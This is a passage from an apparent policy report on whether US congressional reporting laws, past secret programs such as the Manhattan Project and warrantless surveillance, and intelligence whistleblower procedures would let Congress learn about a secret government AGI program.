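The waiver covers the annual reports and the reports on changes in classification, but not the 30-day notice before a program starts. Read literally, the statute therefore entitles the full committees to learn that a waived program exists. But it does not list what the notice must contain, so the department might comply with a code name and a few words about advanced computing. In practice, according to Patell and Guest, only a few leaders and staff on each committee hear about waived programs.

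In December 2021, Congress tried again to protect its access with Section 119a, which forbids the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence to take any action that limits the defense committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction. A committee could cite this ban against a Secretary who refused to show it an AGI program's test results. But Congress left the older waiver in place and did not explain how it fits with the ban. The ban also does not name the President, who could order the results withheld himself.

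Officials could avoid the special access rules by running the program as an ordinary Top Secret project with normal need-to-know controls, which Section 119 does not cover. The program would be somewhat less secret inside the department and would still need money, but the department would not have to give the 30-day notice.

### The Energy Department and everyone else

The Energy Department's laboratories have many of the government's most powerful computers, and Congress divided their special access programs between two laws. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs* covers those at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. As of August 2025, that section required much the same reports and 30-day notice as the Defense Department's law. But the agency's head may also waive the 30-day notice. He must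 then give the information to the chairs and ranking minority members of the defense committees, but the section sets no deadline. An AGI program at a nuclear weapons laboratory could therefore start before anyone in Congress heard of it.

The rest of the Energy Department comes under a general law for other agencies, section 3348 of the U.S. Code. This law is better for Congress in almost every respect. The notice goes to the congressional leadership, the committees that authorize and fund the department, and the main government oversight committee in each chamber. Officials cannot waive the 30-day wait. They can leave information out of a report, but must then give that information to the same leaders and committees. A President who wanted fewer people in Congress to know about a program would have a reason to put it at Los Alamos, which works on nuclear weapons, instead of Argonne, which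 does not.

In 2022 Congress closed much of the remaining gap with Section 3348a of the U.S. Code, which covers any "element or portion of the Federal Government" that the other laws miss. It applies to special access programs and to "any similar sensitive program", including one established "at the direction of the President". The head of the office responsible must notify the four party leaders 30 days before the program begins, brief them before spending any money on it, and report to them every February, with no provision for a waiver.

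This law is weak because it requires notice to only four people. It does not mention their staff or any committee, and party leaders have little time to study a technical program. Two of the four will always lead the minority party in their chamber, so an administration could not notify only its political allies, but those two might not be able to do much with the information.

### Military operations

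The laws on military operations cover uses of an AGI system rather than the program that built it, and they mostly require notice only after the fact. Under section 130f of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense must notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military operation. The term covers operations to kill or capture particular people, operations in self-defense or in defense of foreign partners, and rescues from hostile foreign forces. Using an AI system to plan a war or move supplies toward a border would not require notice under this section.

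Section 395 of the U.S. Code sets the same 48-hour deadline for reporting sensitive cyber operations by the armed forces. It covers operations meant to affect a foreign terrorist organization or a country that US forces are not openly fighting, but only if officials have rated at least one risk medium or high. These risks include damage to bystanders, political retaliation, loss of intelligence and unwanted detection. The Secretary can report other operations if he thinks it appropriate. The department estimates the risks itself, and if it used the AGI system to help, a mistake by the system could also keep Congress from hearing about an operation.

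Section 396 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Defense Department to give Congress the combined results of its legal reviews of cyber weapons every quarter, and to report any use of an approved cyber weapon within 48 hours. The law's phrase "intended for use as a weapon" makes sense for a computer virus but is hard to apply to a general model that can write one when asked. The department might not treat the model as a weapon, and might report only the code the model produced.

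The notice rules do not list the facts a notice must include. A committee could therefore learn that the military had attacked a foreign network without learning that an AI system had found the weakness, chosen the target or acted without human approval. Both cyber laws exclude covert actions, which the President reports to the intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight.

Patel's concern about AI systems that run continuously applies here too. If a model probed thousands of networks without stopping, it would be hard to say what counts as one operation or when the 48 hours start.

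### One program in four places

Suppose the government starts a secret AGI program on June 1, 2027. In August, tests show that the program's model can break into well-defended military networks without human help. The program involves no covert action in this period, and every official obeys the statutes as written. The table shows what the laws would require for each of four places the President could put the program.

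| Home of the program | Who must hear that it exists | Latest time the law allows | What the law requires about the August result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA, as a new controlled access program | The intelligence and appropriations committees and the four party leaders | Before the NSA creates the program | A briefing on the program's activity at least twice a year; either intelligence committee can ask for the result |
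| The Defense Department, as a waived special access program | The defense committees, though in practice perhaps only their leaders and a few staff | May 2 | No specific report |
| A nuclear weapons laboratory in the Energy Department, as a special access program | The defense committees, or only their chairs and ranking members if the agency waives the notice | May 2, or no fixed date after a waiver | A short description of the program the next February, with no duty to mention the result |
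| The White House, using a private company's unreleased model | The four party leaders, if the arrangement counts as a sensitive program; otherwise nobody | May 2, or never | A short description the next February, if the program is in the budget |

Congress would be in the best position if the NSA ran the program. The intelligence committees would know about the program in advance and could ask specifically for the August result. Because the agency must keep them "currently" informed, they should also receive the result before the next briefing, although the agency might spend weeks checking it first. But if the NSA put the program in an existing compartment, the committees might not learn of it until late 2027, when the model would already exist.

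If the program were at the Defense Department, a few congressional leaders would probably learn about it early and then depend on the department for further information. They might ask good questions, and the department would have reason to answer because it needs their votes for its budget. But the statute sets no deadline for telling them about the August result. Members who weren't told about the program would have trouble knowing what to ask for.

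The table's Energy Department case assumes a laboratory that works on nuclear weapons. If the program were at a civilian laboratory, more committees would hear about it by May 2, and officials could not waive the waiting period. If the laboratory ran the program as ordinary classified research, neither special access law would apply, and Congress might see only a larger computing budget.

The White House arrangement is the hardest to fit into any of these laws. Suppose a company gives a few presidential advisers access to an unreleased model, and they use it to plan policy toward a rival country. The model stays on the company's computers, and the government pays nothing. Section 3348a is broad enough for the party leaders to argue that this is a sensitive program established at the President's direction. White House lawyers could answer that a few people using a company's product is not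 a "program", or that it is not "similar" to a special access program because nobody set up special access controls. The ban on spending money before a briefing would not stop the arrangement, because the government spends nothing on it.

The administration might also argue that Congress cannot regulate the President's close advisers in this way. But it would have trouble keeping the arrangement so informal. The August test in this example would need experts in attacking military networks, and most of those in government work for the NSA or the military. Once NSA staff tested the model, the agency would have its own duty to inform the intelligence committees.

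Putting the program outside an intelligence agency would also exclude the intelligence committees, at least formally. The laws on special access programs at the Defense Department and the nuclear agency do not list these committees as recipients. The two committees with the clearest statutory right to ask for an AI system's test results might therefore not know that the system exists.

### What Congress has asked about AI

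Congress has started to ask about advanced AI directly. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which became law in December 2025, has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The act's most relevant provision ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

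The committee consists of senior defense officials, led by the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the country's second-ranking military officer. It must draw up a policy for evaluating and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, study what rival countries are doing, and plan how people could override the department's AI systems. The Deputy Secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress's defense committees by January 31, 2027. The department must publish the report, which must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

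This is a useful report for Congress, but it covers plans and forecasts. The act does not require the department to list its own AGI projects or disclose their test results. A department with a secret AGI program could submit a complete report on AGI policy without revealing the program. The act also does not define AGI. An earlier version of the bill described it as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", according to Lawfare. Without a definition, officials can more easily say that a powerful model does not "approach" AGI.

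It is unclear whether the department created the committee by the first deadline. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material by June 30 showing whether it had. They note that the act does not require an announcement, so the lack of one does not prove that the department missed the date. The act also gives the committee no dedicated staff or money. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked the department to brief congressional staff on its plans within 60 days. Without that kind of pressure, busy senior officials may leave the report to subordinates.

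Another provision, section 1533, sets up a team to assess the AI models that the Defense Department uses. The team has until June 2027 to write a standard assessment method, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. The team must brief the defense committees within 30 days of reaching important milestones. But a "major" system must have at least 500 users in the department each year, and the definition excludes systems used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that these exclusions arguably cover the frontier of the department's own AI work.

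A secret AGI program with 80 cleared users, for example, might advise the Secretary of Defense every day while officially still in testing. The user limit makes sense if Congress wants to avoid assessing every minor tool, but much less sense as a measure of which systems are dangerous.

Congress has required more reporting on autonomous weapons. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Since the fiscal 2024 defense act, the department has had to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act added annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires a written notice within 30 days whenever the department waives the directive's rules. The notice must describe the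 weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex.

These are the most specific AI reporting laws that Congress has passed. They will apply more often under NSPM-11, which orders the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. But they cover weapons, and if an AGI system recommended a target and an officer approved the strike, the department could treat the system as a planning tool rather than a weapon. A notice about a weapon that received a waiver could also become outdated. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress does not require an update when a waiver lasts longer than expected, and suggest requiring one.

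### Bills that are still pending

Many AI bills would give the government more information about private companies without making it tell Congress more about its own activities. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department testing program before deploying them. The department would use what it learned to send Congress a plan for longer-term oversight, which could help Congress understand the most advanced models. But the bill's main duties fall on developers, so it would do little to reveal a model that an agency had built for itself. It would also give the executive branch a large new collection of test results, which officials might classify.

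The annual defense bill is a more likely place for rules about the government's own AI. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the fiscal 2027 bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Basumallik and colleagues examined earlier drafts of both. The House draft gave the Defense Department a year to update its autonomous weapons policy and told it to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate draft went further and set out much of the policy in detail. Congress would have firmer rules for judging the department, but it would still need to know which systems the department was using.

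The drafts also dealt with reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department. That could matter a great deal for an AGI program, because if staff had to record an incident, a committee could later ask for the record. But if the report stayed inside the department, the committee would first have to find out that the incident had happened. Representative Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would have the department's chief digital and AI officer lead the coordination of its AI work. Congress would then have one official to question, as long as the secret program's staff had told that official about it.

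Congress also repeals reporting requirements, often because nobody reads the reports. One of the House Armed Services Committee's drafts for the 2027 bill includes a section titled "Repeal of Certain Reporting and Briefing Requirements". Cutting useless reports saves time, but the repeals may include a requirement that would matter for a program most members have never heard of. The few members who know about the program may not be free to explain why the report should stay.

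## How were earlier secret programs kept from Congress?

Congress wrote some of its current reporting laws because earlier administrations had hidden important programs from most of its members. Three of those programs are well documented: the Manhattan Project, the warrantless surveillance that began in 2001, and the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. For years, officials told only a few congressional leaders about each program, and no reporting law ended the secrecy.

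### The atomic bomb

The Army took over the American atomic bomb project in 1942. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, told people only what they needed to know for their jobs, and he applied this rule to members of Congress, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. At first the project didn't need Congress's help because it spent money that Congress had already given the Army Corps of Engineers. It later drew on a vague War Department budget line called "Expediting Production".

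By early 1944 this was no longer enough. Project leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, so President Franklin Roosevelt told them to brief the party leaders in Congress. On February 18, Secretary of War Henry Stimson met Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House majority and minority leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. He brought Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, and General George Marshall, the head of the Army. Stimson went over the costs, Bush described how destructive the bomb might be, and Marshall explained how it could help win the war. In June, Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators: the party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the two senior members of the subcommittee on military spending, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges.

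Those seven men, out of 531 members of Congress, then helped hide the money. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who reconstructed the episode, put the amount at $800 million, which the bill listed under "expediting production". She read the floor debates in both chambers and found no real discussion of what was in the bill. The leaders also left few records. One senator learned of his briefing by telephone an hour beforehand, and the caller told him not to tell even his staff where he was going.

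Some members noticed the project anyway. Senator Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in war spending, and in 1943 its staff asked about the Hanford works, a plutonium plant near Pasco, Washington. Stimson telephoned Truman on June 17. In the transcript, excerpted online as *Truman* (2005), Stimson said he was one of "two or three men in the whole world" who knew about the plant, and that it was part of an important secret development. "Well, all right then," Truman answered. The War Department also refused to let his committee visit. Truman learned what the plant was for after Roosevelt's death in April 1945 made him President.

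Complaints from Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the Appropriations Committee, led Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) to describe how the department was handling Congress in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*. By that February the project employed 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion, and members were hearing rumors of waste from their constituents. Patterson had recently told a House subcommittee the total cost in a closed session and declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee had not objected. But Engel threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson suggested showing him rough figures for land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

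That May, Groves guided Engel and four colleagues on a two-day tour of the project's Tennessee site, which they had finally been allowed to see, and they left ready to support the next budget. The public learned of the project in August, when the White House announced that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Japan. By then the project had lasted three years and cost some $2 billion, according to Prologue, the magazine of the National Archives.

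The press also helped Groves keep the project secret. In June 1943 the government's Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements including uranium and plutonium. They complied voluntarily, with some lapses. Late that year a Washington Post columnist wrote that Truman's committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state. The censors had the story withdrawn before it spread widely, so other members of Congress lost one of their few chances to read about the project.

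### Surveillance without court orders

In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept communications into and out of the United States without a court order if one party appeared to belong to al-Qaeda or a related group. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required an order from a special court. Bush's authorization also covered other activities that the government kept secret much longer. He renewed it about every 45 days.

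The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a summary by the inspectors general of five agencies, describes who knew about the program. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, explained the program to 80 or 90 of his staff soon after it began. But until May 2003 only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI knew about it: Attorney General John Ashcroft, the intelligence lawyer James Baker, and John Yoo of OLC. Ashcroft approved the first authorization on the day he heard of the program. Working alone, Yoo wrote the legal opinions supporting the program, and his supervisor learned about this work from the news years later. Ashcroft asked to bring in his deputy and his chief of staff, but the White House refused. Bush personally decided all such requests.

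The White House and Hayden first briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees, Representatives Nancy Pelosi and Porter Goss and Senators Bob Graham and Richard Shelby, on October 25, 2001. Officials held about 49 briefings for members of Congress and staff over the program's life, 17 of them before the press exposed it. Until January 2006, the presiding judge was the only member of the surveillance court who knew about the program.

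Seventeen briefings were more than a token effort, but the law already required the President to keep the full intelligence committees informed. The Gang of Eight procedure did not apply to this kind of intelligence gathering, so the administration needed another legal ground for leaving out the other members.

Keeping lawyers out also led to legal mistakes. After Yoo left the department, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith reviewed his opinions and found that he had misdescribed some of what the NSA was doing. Yoo had also argued that the 1978 act did not restrict wartime surveillance, without mentioning that the act allows 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after Congress declares war. That provision suggests Congress meant the act to apply in wartime.

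By March 2004 the two lawyers had persuaded James Comey, who was standing in while Ashcroft was in intensive care, that parts of the program had no legal basis. Comey would not approve its renewal. On March 10, Vice President Dick Cheney and other officials held an emergency meeting with the Gang of Eight, but invited nobody from the Justice Department to explain its objections. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, later testified that the leaders' consensus was that the program should continue. Pelosi and two of the senators who attended disputed this.

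That evening Gonzales and Bush's chief of staff took the renewal to Ashcroft's hospital room. Ashcroft told them that Comey was now the Attorney General. The next day Bush renewed the program in a document that Gonzales signed in place of the Attorney General. In it, Bush claimed that his military powers overrode the 1978 act. Comey and FBI Director Robert Mueller prepared to resign. On March 17, Bush agreed to change or end the activities that the Justice Department considered unlawful.

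Defenders can fairly say that the executive branch corrected itself in this case, but the correction took more than two years and happened only because new lawyers got access to the program. Philbin had to persuade Cheney's lawyer to give Goldsmith access, even though Goldsmith headed the office responsible for the legal opinions.

Congress still had trouble learning about the program after The New York Times revealed part of it in December 2005. At a House Judiciary Committee hearing in April 2006, Gonzales, by then Attorney General, repeatedly said that the answers to members' questions were classified. He also said that classified intelligence was a matter only for the intelligence committees. The committee's Republican chairman, James Sensenbrenner, complained that the administration had put his committee "in the trash heap", FAS reported.

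An internal ethics investigation also failed. In 2006 the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, began looking into their role in the program. Bush refused to give its investigators the clearances they needed, and the office closed the inquiry. That July, Gonzales told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "the President of the United States makes the decisions" about access for anyone not involved in the operations themselves. Bush's control over access let him stop the investigation without claiming executive privilege or defending the program's legality.

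Congress got a fuller account by passing a law in 2008 that ordered the inspectors general to investigate. They interviewed about 200 people, but Yoo, Ashcroft and several other important witnesses did not take part. They published a 38-page summary in July 2009, when the ethics office was again conducting a review. The full report stayed classified until April 2015, when a New York Times lawsuit led the government to release a partly declassified version, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

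### The CIA's prisons

On September 17, 2001, Bush authorized the CIA to capture and detain people who posed a serious terrorist threat, but the authorization did not mention interrogation. The agency took custody of its first prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, the next spring, and that August OLC approved ten harsh interrogation methods for use on him. The CIA held at least 119 people during the program and used such methods on at least 39 of them, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014).

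The CIA told the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee about its interrogation methods in September 2002, after interrogators had already used them. When Bob Graham, the chairman, asked for more information, the CIA did not respond. Its staff noted in internal messages that he would be leaving the committee in January. The CIA did not brief the other members until September 6, 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the program. By then, 117 of the 119 known prisoners had entered CIA custody.

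Many people inside the executive branch knew little more. At the White House's direction, the CIA did not brief the secretaries of state and defense on the details until September 2003. According to an internal CIA email, the White House feared that Secretary of State Colin Powell would "blow his stack" if he found out. CIA records show no briefing of the President on the specific methods before April 2006. The agency's inspector general learned of the program only after a prisoner had died, and by then the CIA had held at least 22 people.

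The leaders who were briefed often got inaccurate information, according to the Senate study. The CIA had justified the program to Congress, the White House and the Justice Department with examples of plots it had stopped and terrorists it had caught. The committee's staff checked 20 of the most prominent examples and found every one wrong in important respects. In some, the success had no connection to anything prisoners said during or after the harsh interrogations. In others, the CIA already had the information from another source, or the prisoner had given it before the harsh treatment began.

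In its June 2013 reply, the CIA admitted that it had managed the program badly, especially early on, and had made some inaccurate statements about it. But it denied that it had systematically and intentionally misled Congress or anyone else. It also maintained that prisoners who went through the harsh interrogations had provided intelligence that helped stop attacks.

The committee's staff did not interview the CIA officials involved, which is a real weakness of the study. A criminal investigation into the destruction of interrogation videotapes had put some of them in legal jeopardy, so the staff relied on CIA records and on interviews that others had conducted. The committee's vice chairman, Saxby Chambliss, and five other Republican senators wrote separate minority views. Document Afterlives, an online archive, links the study to these views and to the CIA's reply. The lack of interviews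 matters most for judging whether officials meant to mislead, and much less for the dates of the briefings, which CIA records can establish.

To check the CIA's claims, the committee's staff read more than six million pages of records. They worked at a facility the CIA leased because the agency would not let them do the research in the committee's offices. Dianne Feinstein told the Senate in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study* (2014) that the review had taken five and a half years. The 6,700-page study remained classified when the committee published its summary.

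Telling more members affected what Congress was willing to do. About a year after the full committees learned of the program, House and Senate negotiators voted to limit the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. Both chambers had passed the bill by February 2008. Bush vetoed it, so the law did not change, but members were able to vote on the program.

### The case for secrecy

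Officials had serious reasons for secrecy in all three cases. Groves and his colleagues feared that Germany would speed up its own bomb project if it learned of theirs, and they wanted to use the weapon by surprise. Hayden said the surveillance program would almost certainly have identified and located two of the September 11 hijackers if it had existed before the attacks. The CIA warned the White House that people would die if its interrogations ended. Defenders can also point out that elected leaders of both parties knew about each program. The seven leaders who heard about the bomb in 1944 readily agreed to help, and Hayden said no member he briefed ever suggested stopping the surveillance.

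The argument for secrecy is strongest for the atomic bomb, because the country was fighting a world war and a careless question on the House floor could have revealed something important to Germany. Even so, the secrecy worked better against Congress than against foreign spies. The project's 1944 internal history claimed that prompt action had kept spies from learning much, but *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) points out that this was mistaken.

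The White House trusted at least 80 NSA employees with the surveillance program but would not trust the Deputy Attorney General with it. The need to keep the program secret from al-Qaeda does not explain that choice. The secrecy made the program less useful. CIA officials told the inspectors general that too few working-level analysts had access to the program's intelligence. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that this intelligence had helped in some FBI counterterrorism investigations but generally played a limited role.

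The CIA's security argument is the hardest to accept, because the agency gave classified information about the interrogations to selected reporters before it briefed the full committee. In 2005 a senior CIA counterterrorism official explained the reason to a colleague, writing that "we either get out and sell, or we get hammered". He worried that Congress would cut the agency's authority and budget.

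It is also unclear how much the briefed leaders could have done. Graham asked questions and got no answers. Hayden's account of the surveillance briefings does not show that the leaders agreed to everything, because some disputed what Gonzales later said about their views.

| Program | Legal duty to tell Congress at the time | Who in Congress knew | Time until wider disclosure | What ended the secrecy |
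|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | No specific reporting law, though the project needed Congress to provide money | Seven leaders by June 1944; five House members toured a site in May 1945 | About 3 years | The government announced the bomb after using it |
| Warrantless surveillance | Keep both intelligence committees informed | At first four committee leaders; the Gang of Eight by March 2004 | About 4 years | The New York Times |
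| CIA detention and interrogation | Report covert actions to both intelligence committees, or to the Gang of Eight in exceptional cases | The Senate committee's two leaders from September 2002; its other members from September 2006 | About 4½ years | Press reports, then Bush's acknowledgment |

The times in the table may be misleadingly short, because the table can't include programs that are still secret. The cases also overrepresent concealment, since agencies have presumably reported many secret programs properly without attracting much attention.

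### Could it happen with AGI?

People who propose a government AGI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, but an administration would find it hard to copy that project's secrecy. To build an AGI system from scratch, the government would need huge numbers of advanced chips, a lot of electricity and researchers who now work for private companies. Chipmakers, utilities and the researchers' former colleagues would all notice signs of this. The government also no longer has an Office of Censorship to ask newspapers not to report on it.

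Edmondson found that people in Congress doubted members could keep such a secret today, because one of them would leak it for attention. She was less sure it would leak, because only a few senior members would know, and in her experience members who reach the intelligence and armed services committees tend to be discreet.

The size of the Manhattan Project did not reveal its purpose either. Engel knew that the government was spending a fortune in Tennessee but could not find out why. An AGI program might be easier to disguise, because private companies now routinely build large data centers, while a vast secret plant near Pasco had no obvious ordinary explanation in 1943. A member of Congress could know the location, cost and power consumption of a government data center without knowing what its models could do.

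The two later programs are closer to what an administration could do with a company's existing model. Neither needed a new city or a large new appropriation. Both depended on private workers, and contractors made up 85 percent of the CIA's detention and interrogation workforce by 2008. These workers mostly kept quiet, so an AGI program that used private staff would not necessarily leak quickly. Gonzales told the inspectors general that the Attorney General's approval of the surveillance mattered partly because it reassured the companies' cooperating employees that the program was legal. An AI company asked to supply an unreleased model might want the same reassurance, and a secret OLC opinion could provide it.

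Officials can also hide what a program does after its existence becomes public. In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the new chairman of the joint committee on atomic energy, said he did not know how many atomic bombs the country had, although his committee had a legal right to full information. The surveillance program was already public when Gonzales refused to answer questions about it in 2006. If Congress funded an AGI program openly, as the U.S.-China commission proposed, officials could still withhold its test results and uses from Congress.

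Even a committee that received those results might not be able to rely on them. If officials reported the ten tests on which a model behaved safely and left out the two on which it did not, every statement in the report would be true, but members would still be misled. To catch the omission, their staff would need the original test records and enough expertise to understand them. The Senate committee eventually got the CIA's records, but only after Obama had ended the program.

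The government also could not use the bomb without revealing it. An AGI system could plan military operations or search Americans' messages for years without any public event revealing it. In that respect it would be more like the surveillance program, which became public because people talked to reporters. If a secret AGI program began in June 2027 and stayed hidden as long as these three did, most members of Congress would learn about it between 2030 and 2032.

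## Can inspectors general and whistleblowers get the facts out?

The warrantless surveillance program became public because insiders talked to reporters, but people who give reporters classified information can go to prison. Congress has created a lawful alternative for intelligence workers, who can take a complaint to an inspector general and, through that office, to the House and Senate intelligence committees. Officials resisted sending Congress two important complaints made this way, one from 2019 and one from 2025.

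### From a complaint to the committees

The main procedure is in section 3033 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*. This inspector general oversees work across the intelligence agencies, under the general supervision of the Director of National Intelligence. Employees of the agencies and of their contractors can use the procedure.

The complaint must raise an "urgent concern". That can be a serious problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, as long as it is more than a disagreement about policy. It can also be a false statement to Congress about an important fact, a willful withholding of one, or a reprisal against someone who reported an urgent concern. The complaint then moves in four steps:

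1. The employee gives the inspector general a written complaint and confirms that she intends to take it to Congress.
2. Within 14 days of that confirmation, the inspector general decides whether the complaint appears credible.
3. The inspector general sends a credible complaint to the Director, who has seven days to forward it to the two committees with any comments.
4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may contact the committees herself. She must first notify the Director through the inspector general, then obtain and follow the Director's instructions for doing so securely.

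The fourth step sets no deadline for the Director to send the instructions, which officials call security guidance. A Director can therefore stall a complaint, including one about the Director, by never sending them. Requiring the guidance helps protect secrets, since an employee who described an intercepted call in an ordinary email could expose how the government got it. The requirement also keeps the agency head involved, which partly answers OLC's 1998 objection to letting employees decide alone what Congress sees. But a seven-day limit on sending the guidance would serve both purposes just as well.

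Without the guidance, the employee can still tell members or staff of the intelligence committees that she filed a complaint and when. A court probably can't help her, because the statute bars courts from reviewing any "action taken" by the Director or the inspector general under this procedure. Her lawyers could argue that doing nothing is not an action, but a court might not accept that.

### The Ukraine complaint

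In August 2019 Inspector General Michael Atkinson received a complaint about a phone call between President Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine. Trump had asked Zelensky, as a "favor", to announce an investigation of Democrats including Joe Biden. Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director should then have had seven days to forward it, but his office asked OLC whether the law applied.

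The Justice Department's OLC concluded in *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) that the statute did not require the Director to send the complaint to Congress. It reasoned that the President's alleged conduct did not relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the Director's authority.

This reading is somewhat persuasive, because a President talking to a foreign leader is normally conducting diplomacy. But it also let the President's own lawyers overrule an inspector general on a complaint about the President. Atkinson told the House Intelligence Committee on September 9 that the complaint existed, and the administration released it later that month under heavy public pressure. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020.

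In 2022, Congress changed the statute to give the inspector general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. An urgent concern can now involve any intelligence activity of the federal government, whether or not the Director is in charge of it. OLC could no longer use the same argument in the same way. But the complaint must still concern an intelligence activity, and a President could still claim a constitutional right to withhold it.

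In April 2026, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard released documents about the 2019 case. ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) accuses Atkinson of relying on secondhand accounts and never requesting the transcript of the call. It also alleges that the complainant hid from Atkinson's investigators an earlier contact with Democratic committee staff. These would be fair criticisms of a full investigation, but under the law Atkinson had 14 days to determine only whether the complaint *appeared* credible.

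Gabbard's office then sent the Justice Department at least one criminal referral over the complaint and Atkinson's handling of it, as Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas reported for CNN. Senator Mark Warner (2026) said in *Warner Statement on Gabbard's Criminal Referral of Lawful Whistleblower* that it appeared to be "a retaliatory act for whistleblowing itself". A referral is only a request to investigate, but anyone considering the procedure now knows that a later official may ask prosecutors to look at the complaint almost seven years afterward.

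### The complaint about the Director

By then Gabbard was herself the subject of a complaint. In spring 2025 an intelligence agency employee alleged that a highly classified report had gone to too few people "for political purposes". The employee also alleged that an agency's lawyers had failed, for political reasons, to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. The classified report described an intercepted call in which two foreign nationals discussed someone close to Trump, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*.

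Whistleblower Aid (2026), which represents the complainant, set out the chronology in a letter to Gabbard's general counsel. The complainant finished filing on May 21, 2025. On June 6 the office of Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, replied that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that it could not determine whether they appeared credible. The complainant asked for security guidance the same day. On June 9, after receiving new evidence, Johnson found that the first allegation did not appear credible, but she still could not assess the second. The complainant's lawyers say they learned of this finding only in February 2026, although the statute requires the inspector general to notify a complainant within three days of each action.

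The inspector general's office asked for the guidance at least once a month, and Christopher Fox, a former Gabbard aide, kept asking after he became inspector general in October. Gabbard's general counsel told Fox that "complexity in the classification" had contributed to the delay, according to *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026). Gabbard told him in December that she had not known about the request and would provide the guidance as soon as she could. She approved delivery to Congress on January 30, 2026. In the first days of February, Fox's office let the Gang of Eight read a heavily redacted copy. They could not take notes and had to return the copy.

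Gabbard's office denied delaying anything and said the classified details required a long legal and security review. Fox's account supports part of this. He told Congress that the underlying report was the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern complaint, and that the agency that produced it would normally describe it only orally, to the Gang of Eight. But if the agency already had a way to brief those eight people, it is hard to see why reaching them took eight months. The general counsel also argued that the law sets no deadline for guidance. Whistleblower Aid conceded that he might be "technically correct" but accused Gabbard of deliberate obstruction.

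Perhaps nobody told Gabbard about the request, but her agency's lawyers had had it since June, and Whistleblower Aid addressed a letter to her about it on November 21. If an agency's lawyers can hold a request for six months by mistake, an employee can lose her access to Congress even if nobody intends it.

Warner said the law required Gabbard to deliver the complaint within 21 days, the sum of the 14-day and seven-day limits. The inspector general's office applies the seven-day limit only to complaints that appear credible, according to a flowchart in the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026). The statute's wording gives Warner some support, because it requires the inspector general to send the Director the complaint along with the determination, without requiring that the determination be favorable. It does not specify what should happen when an inspector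 general cannot decide.

The two parties also disagreed about the allegations. Tom Cotton and Rick Crawford, the Republican chairs of the intelligence committees, rejected the complaint. Cotton agreed that it did not appear credible and called it another effort by the President's critics to undermine policies they disliked (Klepper, 2026, *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*). The complainant's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, replied that nobody could fairly reach Cotton's conclusion from such a heavily redacted copy. Fox said he would not have considered the complaint an urgent concern but respected Johnson's decision. Cotton's and Fox's views are reasons to doubt the complaint, but Johnson's finding covered only one of the two allegations.

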